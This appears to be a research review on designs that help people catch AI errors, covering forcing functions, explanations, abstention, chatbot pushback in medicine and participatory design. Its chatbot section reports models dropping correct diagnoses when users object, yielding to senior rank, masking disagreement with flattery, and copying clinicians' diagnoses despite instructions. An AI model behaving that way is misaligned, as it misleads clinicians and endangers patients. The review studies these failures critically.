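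Buçinca and colleagues' experiment gives uneven support to their claim, often cited by later writers, that people dislike the designs that protect them best. Participants who trusted the system less, or were less keen to use it, did better when the AI was wrong, but this may only mean that people who notice mistakes lose trust. Average trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the immediate suggestions. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for the immediate suggestions.

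The same study compared people high and low in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing designs raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group), so the gap appeared only when they also had to find the best replacement. In a loan-approval study, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in need for cognition, so the trait may matter only for some tasks.

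Making people work without the answer can also help them later. In an experiment with 251 participants, *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) compared an AI recommendation with an explanation to an explanation given as feedback. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible improvement, the recommendation raised performance by 0.34 while people had it, and the feedback raised it by 0.16. In a test afterwards, the gains were 0.21 for the recommendation and 0.33 for the feedback. People who have learned the task have a better chance of noticing when the algorithm is wrong.

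### Adapting the support to each user

If people respond differently to the same interface, software could choose a different kind of help for each of them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to do this. Participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The researchers first gave 142 people various kinds of help at random, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice on request. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds the actions leading to the best results, to learn which kind suited each situation. The system accounted for the person's need for cognition and the AI's uncertainty.

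In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people were significantly more accurate when the system chose what help to give them to maximise accuracy than when they always received a recommendation with an explanation. Harvard's engineering school reported in 2026 that in many cases the person and the AI together outperformed either alone, which is rare for combinations of people and AI. Choosing the help to maximise learning produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the smaller experiment, and only among people low in need for cognition.

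In the same study, people low in need for cognition were unlikely to request advice when it appeared only on demand. An on-demand button may therefore protect these users from bad advice mainly because they rarely see any advice.

Adaptive support can raise accuracy without making participants better at catching errors, because a system that holds back recommendations when the AI is uncertain removes some errors before anyone sees them. This benefit depends on how well the system's uncertainty estimates predict its errors. An employer would also need a personality score for every member of staff, and many staff might not want to provide one.

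### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

The experiments described earlier found little sign that explanations help people catch errors by exposing the faulty reasoning behind them. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason. In the study, 200 online participants classified prices with an AI's help, and some of them also saw how particular features had affected each AI estimate.

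The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the result, both of which were associated with more such cases. An average over all participants can therefore hide both effects. Matschak and colleagues varied only the explanations, so the evidence for the roles of trust and responsibility is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the explanations themselves. They found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong answer by following good advice.

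The form of an explanation may also matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. An AI gave them verdicts that were right 80% of the time. These verdicts appeared alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both.

Written reasoning made people accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts and reject fewer of its right ones. Without highlighting, acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from 66% to 75% among tutors and from about 76% to 80% among lay people. With no AI, both groups had misjudged just over half of the items the AI got wrong. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. Both raised the average time per item from 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and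 13.

Written reasoning, like the extra typing in the emissions experiment, thus made people more willing to accept whatever the AI proposed. The AI can argue as fluently for a wrong verdict as for a right one, so its reasoning helps only if it points the reader to something she can check and knows how to judge. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, which they could find by comparing two numbers. They caught only 31% of the errors they had to apply a definition to find, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen.

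In the meal experiment, adding the AI's percentage confidence to the immediate suggestion whenever it was unsure did not significantly change users' performance or ratings, even though it showed them which suggestions to check. Perhaps people treated a low percentage as further evidence that the system could detect when it was likely to be wrong, or perhaps they had no better answer of their own and so could not act on the warning.

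A confidence figure can also leave out an important source of uncertainty, since equally good models may disagree about the same person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, to predict each applicant's chance of admission. The models gave over 70% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

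Seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. Officers read the score alongside essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use it as a cutoff or a default. Arbitrary differences between the trained models therefore had little effect on applicants' chances. But admissions have no correct answer to compare decisions with, so the result doesn't show that officers recognised unreliable scores. They may have given every score little weight, in which case even reliable scores would have done little to improve their decisions. The experiment also didn't test a display of the score's uncertainty, which could hardly change the decisions of officers who were already paying the score little attention.

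### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A more radical design leaves the recommendation out. The case for it is that people, including experts, anchor on the algorithm's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

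The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But the measured rate of automation bias was about 7%, counting cases in which an expert was right alone and then followed the AI to a wrong answer. Time limits did not make these cases more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI more under time pressure. Those with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

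One way to express this kind of influence is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more under time limits. They call this anchoring, but some of it may be sensible, since they also note that moving about halfway towards an independent and well-meant opinion is generally reasonable. Errors grew when time was short, which is a clearer sign of trouble because hospitals are likely to introduce such tools where pathologists are busiest.

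Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested what happens when people see the evidence but no recommendation. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and decided whether a particular theme was present. A control group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and the third could explore alternative interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation, a design Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven because users form and test their own idea of the answer.

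Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they say yes:

Sensitivity (d′) = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Criterion (c) = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

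The hit rate is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent themes that she accepts. Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A lower criterion means that she says yes on weaker evidence. Take two people who each judge 100 real themes and 100 absent ones:

| | Cautious person | Less cautious person |
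|---|---|---|
| Real themes accepted | 69 | 84 |
| Real themes missed | 31 | 16 |
| Absent themes accepted | 16 | 31 |
| Total errors | 47 | 47 |
| Sensitivity | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Criterion | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Both people make 47 errors and are equally good at telling real themes from absent ones, but the less cautious person makes almost twice as many false identifications. If the task were matching suspects to evidence, she would accuse about twice as many innocent people. This difference would not appear in a report that gave only their accuracy.

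Benk and Miller found smaller shifts than in this example. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, and the largest shift came with the explanation and signs of uncertainty. The criterion in the hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from the control group's. Participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their criterion was no more stable. All participants were lay people, so these results provide little evidence about professionals.

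Benk and Miller describe the shift towards saying yes to a theme as a hidden bias, which is fair if a false yes is the worse mistake. In their experiment, however, people without recommendations were reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them towards the neutral point. Saying yes was also different from agreeing with the AI, which sometimes recommended no. Whether an institution should worry about the shift depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It should also consider the extra time, since hypothesis-driven decisions took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation. Over 100 decisions, this adds more than half an hour with no measurable gain in accuracy.

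### Withholding doubtful recommendations

A system can also give recommendations in most cases and abstain in the rest. This should help where people do better alone than with the advice. The results of the meal experiment allow a rough estimate of where that point lies. With an immediate suggestion, participants chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right and 8% when it was wrong. Without any AI, they were right on about 40% and 49% of the same questions. If p is the probability that a suggestion is right, the two arrangements give equal accuracy when:

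0.72p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.40p + 0.49(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.56. Withholding suggestions less likely than this to be right would have raised accuracy, while withholding better ones would have reduced it. The calculation assumes that people treat doubtful suggestions like any others and that the system estimates its own reliability accurately. Even with abstention, the system would still show wrong suggestions when its confidence in them was high.

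When an AI sometimes withholds advice, people may also respond differently to the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. Participants used an AI that either always gave advice or openly withheld it some of the time. The abstentions were random and the quality of the advice stayed the same, so any difference came from the experience of using a selective system.

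Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to reduced mental effort, because these participants had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. When the AI always gave advice, they accepted less of it as the session went on, even though it remained sound. In a field study the researchers cite, the effort of dealing with AI results led radiologists in two of three departments to stop using them.

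All the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Accepting advice more readily could do harm when the advice is wrong, especially if users assume that a system that sometimes withholds recommendations must be right whenever it gives one. Testing this would require adding faulty recommendations and counting how many of them users catch.

### Comparing the designs

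An agency choosing between these designs first has to decide which error it most wants to avoid. The table compares each design with a recommendation that users can freely accept or reject, or with the simplest version in the same experiment. The tasks differed, and most participants were lay people in short online sessions, so the entries show the direction of each effect but do not rank the designs.

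| Design | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Time | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right answer when rejecting | More | Less | Extra typing for each rejection | Unclear |
| Cognitive forcing | Less | Probably slightly more | 30 seconds longer in the waiting version | More complex to use, with similar trust and willingness to use |
| Support adapted to the user | Unclear, although accuracy rises | Unclear, although accuracy rises | Unclear | Unclear |
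| Written explanation | More | Less | About 5 seconds longer | Unclear |
| Highlighting | No clear change | No clear change | About 5 seconds longer | Unclear |
| Confidence shown when the AI is unsure | No clear change | No clear change | Unclear | No clear change |
| Evidence without a recommendation | No recommendation to accept, and users say yes less readily | No recommendation to reject | About 20 seconds longer | Unclear |
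| Abstaining in some cases | Unclear, because all the advice was sound | Less among self-rated experts, perhaps more among others | Unclear | Less burdensome for self-rated experts |

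## What changes when the adviser is a chatbot?

In all of these designs, a recommendation stays the same once it is on the screen, even if the user objects. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to what the user writes, so it can respond to an objection by changing its advice or defending it. The result of a user's correction therefore depends partly on how the model responds to disagreement.

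A chatbot may drop a correct answer because the user objects, which researchers call sycophancy, or keep a wrong answer despite a sound objection.

A chatbot's mistakes can also be harder to spot than a wrong score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that language models state fabricated facts in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones, often with the citations and structure of expert writing. Users may mistake this polish for reliability, especially when the answer fits what they already believe.

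### An objection with and without evidence

Suppose a clinician tells a chatbot about a man with a swollen, painful calf two days after a long flight. The chatbot suggests a blood clot in a deep vein, with a probability of 50%. The clinician replies that it is a muscle strain.

In one version of the exchange, she adds that an ultrasound scan that morning found no clot. If such scans detect 95% of clots and wrongly report one in 5% of healthy veins, then:

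Probability of a clot after a clear scan = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

A well-behaved model moves the strain to the top of its list, gives the scan as the reason, and mentions the small chance that the scan missed a clot. A model that kept recommending treatment for a clot would be resisting a sound correction.

In the other version, she says only that she is sure it is a strain, and repeats this when the model asks why. A well-behaved model then repeats that the flight and the swelling both fit a clot, suggests a scan to check, and leaves the decision to her.

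The clinician's opinion is still evidence, because she has examined the leg and the model has not. If clinicians like her diagnose a strain in 80% of patients who have one and in 40% of patients who have a clot, the model should lower its estimate of the probability of a clot from 50% to 33%. Repeating her opinion adds no information, so a model that moves further towards her each time she insists is responding to pressure.

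*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) counts a model's reply as sycophantic only if its medical claim shifts towards the user's false one, so a softer tone or a polite acknowledgement does not count. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves its top score of 5 for replies that neither give in nor become rigid, and that explain the clinical grounds for disagreeing. A reply that holds its position without explaining why the user is wrong scores 3.

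### How often do models abandon right answers?

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to a patient who disagrees without offering new evidence. In each conversation, a simulated patient described the symptoms from one of 1,391 cases, then pressed a mistaken belief about the diagnosis over three more messages without adding any clinical facts. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and switched to some other diagnosis in 19.5%. When the patient expressed doubt without naming a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time, so much of the switching seems to be a reaction to disagreement itself.

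The test included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two widely used chat assistants. When the patient's belief was a plausible alternative to the right diagnosis, Claude adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They changed their leading diagnosis more often, in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations respectively, so counting only the times a model adopts the patient's belief misses most of the changes. When the researchers had made up the disease, Claude never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and the open model Gemma 3 27B accepted it in half.

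Some of those changes may have been harmless or even improvements, because more than 60% of the cases came from a collection so hard that models often start with the wrong diagnosis. The easier, exam-style cases are clearer evidence of damage. Every model lost accuracy on them, by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points when the patient's belief was plausible, and the two commercial models lost about 12 points each. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Leaving it on might have reduced the losses or helped the models to justify the belief.

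A clinician's objection may carry more weight with a model than a patient's. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, tested an older generation of models, so their results are best read as a record of those models. By the third message, GPT-4o had abandoned 16% of its correct diagnoses when repeatedly asked to check its answer, and 96% when the objections came from a simulated chief of medicine. If newer models still respond to rank, the most senior people in a hospital would get the least independent advice.

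A chatbot's reply can sound like a concession even when its advice has not changed. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, scripted challenges to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. The models apologised to the user, praised her or sided with her in 85% of replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. Most replies with an explicit apology left the claim unchanged. The share of replies that abandoned the claim ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether the claims were correct, so a high rate of keeping them could mean good judgement or stubbornness.

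If a chatbot tells a clinician "you're right to question that" and then repeats its original diagnosis, she may stop reading before she reaches the diagnosis. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models obscure their disagreement with affirming phrases in five languages, and that the phrasing is related to how well a reply corrects people's false beliefs. Even the two expert annotators in Alnasser and colleagues' study agreed only 69% of the time on whether a reply had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim.

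### Does objecting repair wrong answers?

A test that counts only abandoned right answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its mind. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, also counted repaired wrong answers. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much they could write before settling on a final answer. The short limit was 96 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the long one was 1,024. Two of the models gave these results on a general-knowledge test:

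| Model and reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room to reason, the models repaired far more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. The net effect also depends on how often the first answer was right:

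Change in accuracy = share wrong at first × repair rate − share right at first × abandonment rate

Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first, so with long replies the change is 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or 5.7 points. Challenging every answer helps as long as:

Initial accuracy < repair rate ÷ (repair rate + abandonment rate)

The threshold for Qwen3-4B is 76%. As with overrides, challenging answers indiscriminately does more harm the more often the adviser is right. A user who asks "Are you sure?" only when something looks wrong should do better than the formula predicts.

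*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges offering no argument or evidence led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that the study used short factual questions. A model that has a date or name wrong cannot work out the right one by thinking longer, but it can often reason its way to the right answer when given four options.

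A model that weighs evidence should also give up its least firmly held answers first. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the released models, when asked whether they were sure, abandoned over half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. When the user instead proposed a particular answer, three of the model families adopted it about equally often regardless of how firmly they had held their own. The paper calls this compliance rather than an update on evidence.

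Training a model to stand firm can make it worse at accepting valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues trained small open models on examples of correct diagnoses that survived pressure. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had kept fewer than 2% of its correct diagnoses under pressure, and after training it kept 99.8%. The researchers then gave models valid clinical evidence against their wrong diagnoses, and compared their method with two others:

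| Training method | Valid corrections accepted | Right response overall |
|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98% | 36% |
| PBT | 78% | 68% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 60% | 90% |

The right response was to change a wrong diagnosis when the evidence contradicted it and to keep a correct one when challenged without evidence. Firmer models did better overall, partly because most of the initial diagnoses were right. But clinicians don't object at random. If a clinician brought up a test result mainly when the model was wrong, the firmest model would reject four in ten of her corrections.

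Lee found a similar trade-off when he altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. One setting stopped the model from abandoning right answers, but it also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. He tested this only on answers given without reasoning, and his other results suggest that the two tendencies separate when a model can finish its reasoning.

There is less evidence on how the leading models treat sound objections, since Manoranjan and colleagues' patients never supplied new clinical facts. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scenarios in which companies' use of AI was associated with better or worse results but might not have caused them. The models declined to infer a cause in at least 91.7% of replies when asked to assess the evidence academically, but in at most 18.3% when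 asked for practical advice. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships then restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of the replies that lacked it.

A manager who knows what to ask can therefore get better advice from the same model. But caution was the right response in every scenario, so the experiment does not show whether the request would also make models withdraw well-founded causal claims.

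### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, used a randomised trial to test whether doctors catch a chatbot's errors. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

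*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points, even though consulting the model was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

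No group worked without the model, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also measured how doctors used planted advice and did not test whether they could have corrected the model's errors by arguing with it.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on a standard test, as well as a rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The researchers based both the rating and the signal on scores from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

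The traffic light may have worked better than the AI's own confidence figure did in the meal experiment because it came from other models, which may not share ChatGPT's mistakes. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It is also unclear whether the physicians examined the doubtful cases more closely or just deferred to the traffic light. If they deferred, they would be exposed to its errors too.

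Doctors may be less easily swayed by a chatbot in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from notes by those who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, since the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

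### Showing disagreement instead of a verdict

A system can show a clinician where she and the model differ and leave her to resolve the differences. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built such a system by giving GPT-4, now an old model, detailed instructions. The clinician and the model each analysed a case. The system then combined their diagnoses in a table that showed who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The clinician could also question the model further.

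Seventy American physicians took part. Those who used only conventional resources, such as medical databases, scored 75% on average. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own answers first scored 82%. The difference between these last two groups could be due to chance. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot had not significantly improved physicians' performance. The comparison favours the new design, but the participants in the earlier trial also had much less experience with AI.

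Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the system and fell in 12. The model alone scored 87%, so the trial does not show that discussion added anything to the model's own analysis. It does include one successful correction. The model had written that a patient had a fever, a physician objected that the case description did not say so, and the model corrected its answer, noting that 99.6°F was too low to count.

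Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's suggestion resembles a cognitive forcing function and guards against deference to the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports such deference even among physicians who saw the AI's suggestion first. With a chatbot, however, the clinician's answer can influence the model's response.

### When the model has already adapted to the user

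Everett and colleagues compared the model's list of diagnoses with the clinician's in a sample of 58 cases. When the model had not seen the clinician's three diagnoses, its list contained all three 3% of the time. When the clinician had pasted them in with the case, its list contained all three 48% of the time, even though the model had been instructed to disregard them. The researchers ran this analysis after the trial, on only 29 cases of each kind, but the gap is wide.

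Agreement between two opinions is much weaker evidence that they are right when one has shaped the other. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question a clinician is right 70% of the time and a model 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If the model instead copies the clinician's answer in a random half of cases, they are right only 78% of the time when they agree. If it always copies her answer, that figure falls to 70%, the same as for her answer alone, though she may feel surer of it.

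Overrides become harder to interpret for the same reason. The clinician who insisted on a muscle strain without giving evidence might have led the model to move the strain to the top of its list. If the hospital stored only the last recommendation and her decision, she would appear to have followed the advice. If it stored only the first recommendation and her decision, she would appear to have overridden it, and the model's later change would be missing. Neither record would show that a patient with a 33% chance of a clot went without a scan because the model's agreement only repeated the clinician's own judgement.

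The measures of reliance described earlier have the same weakness, since they compare a person's answers with a fixed recommendation. To use them with a chatbot, a hospital would have to save the model's answer before the clinician gives her opinion, then record her objection, any new evidence in it, the revised advice and the final decision. It could also give the case to a fresh copy of the model, with the new test results but without her opinion. The copy's answer would still not be fully independent of her opinion if it relied on her account of the case, because a clinician who suspects a strain may mention the man's weekend football but forget the flight.

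## What does participatory design contribute?

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them real influence over the result. They can change the tool itself, ideally before it gives any advice, whereas a clinician who gets a chatbot to revise its diagnosis affects the advice for only one patient. Small studies suggest that people who take part trust the tool more and consider it fairer, but there is little evidence on whether they also get better at noticing its mistakes.

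### More than consultation

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces participatory design to 1960s Scandinavia, where it began as a way to involve workers in planning their own jobs and workplaces. Computing researchers later adopted it. Its defining feature is that researchers and users share control over the technology.

Participatory design lets people change a tool's goal, its data, its recommendations or the rules for overriding it, and even decide that it shouldn't be built. An agency that only consults people asks for their opinions but makes every decision itself. For example, a housing office that plans to rank homeless applicants by risk might consult caseworkers about whether the score is easy to read. If the project were participatory, the caseworkers could replace the measure of risk or persuade the office to spend the money on housing instead.

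Dekker and colleagues argue in *Co-designing algorithms for governance* that transparency and regulation come too late because they leave developers to build the algorithm on their own. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Almada, who wants a representative sample of stakeholders to help design a system so that fewer people need to appeal its decisions.

The people who use a tool and the people it affects may want different things from it. A caseworker may want a score that is quick to produce and easy to defend, while a housing applicant wants somewhere to live. If only caseworkers help design the tool, it may suit them at the applicants' expense.

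### A food charity's voting algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and canteens with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Employees called dispatchers used to choose the recipients by hand. On a busy day, each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place, and they often chose whichever organisation was convenient. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

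The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' work and distribute the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh need against driving distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so short drives suit the volunteers but leave poorer neighbourhoods with less food.

Lee and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. They picked the factors that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews about what makes an allocation fair and that reliable data could measure. These were travel time, type of food, the number of clients an organisation served, the poverty, income and food access of their neighbourhood, and how recently and how often the organisation had received donations.

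Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. From these choices, a program estimated how much each factor mattered to that person:

Recipient's score = sum of (weight of each factor × its value for that recipient)

The method assumes that people's choices vary somewhat at random, so a few inconsistent answers have little effect. Participants could also write their own rules by assigning points to each factor. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count.

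Of the 15 people who completed every session, ten said that the model the program had learned from their choices represented them better, and five preferred the rules they had written themselves. In a test on 50 new pairs, the learned models matched people's choices 83% of the time on average, and the written rules matched 78%. One shelter director chose his own rules even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, so he trusted his rules more than his case-by-case choices.

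The method used to ask people about their preferences can affect what they appear to want. One of the charity's staff stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs of options, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. Whoever chooses the method therefore has some influence over the resulting policy, even if every participant answers honestly.

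### From individual models to a recommendation

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points based on its position on each ballot. With three options, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's members share its votes equally, so one staff member's model counts about five times as much as the model of one person from a recipient organisation.

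Suppose that organisation A is close to the donor in a comfortable area, C is far away in a very poor one, and B is in between. If everyone in a group agrees, the points might be:

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
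| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

B wins because nobody ranks it last. If each group had voted only for its favourite, A would have won with 46 votes and B would have come last with 19.

The dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final choice. For each one, the screen shows its score next to the highest possible score, which indicates how far the participants agree. It also shows the average rank each group gave the organisation and highlights any factor on which it is in the top tenth. Almost all participants liked having a person make the final choice. One staff member mentioned a recipient who loves peaches and bakes pies with them, a detail no database would record.

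Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had already placed. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

| | Dispatchers' actual choices | Algorithm in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
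| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. Random choice spread the food more evenly than the algorithm, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favour poorer areas. These results don't show how much the participants contributed, because the researchers compared the algorithm with human dispatchers and random choice, but not with an algorithm an engineer had written alone using the same factors.

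The simulation also included only some of the constraints dispatchers face, such as opening hours, and no dispatcher chose among the 12 options. It therefore shows that the algorithm's choices were promising, but not whether dispatchers would override the right ones.

### Frontline knowledge about a housing score

Some staff already know where a tool goes wrong but have little power to act on it. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a tool that ranks homeless people for scarce housing. They gave the tool a pseudonym, but the technical reports they cite come from Allegheny County, which also runs the child-protection tool. They spoke to four county workers, five people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

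To explain the tool to people with no technical training, the researchers drew a comic strip for each of eight stages of its design, such as choosing the data. Each strip introduced a design decision and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. In most strips, the last panel showed what the county had done. The researchers met participants one at a time so that homeless people could speak freely, and they passed anonymous comments between the groups.

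The tool uses county records to estimate the chance that, within the next year, an applicant will visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental hospital at public expense or go to jail. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

Workers described scores they believed were wrong. One told of a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Another pointed out that a person who stops going to the emergency room may have moved into a tent and become sicker. A formerly homeless man described leaving a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. People who avoid hospitals for such reasons can look less vulnerable in the records than they are.

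Kuo and colleagues did not check the disputed scores against what later happened to the applicants, so the claim that the scores were wrong rests on the workers' judgement. Still, the workers cited information they had that was missing from the records.

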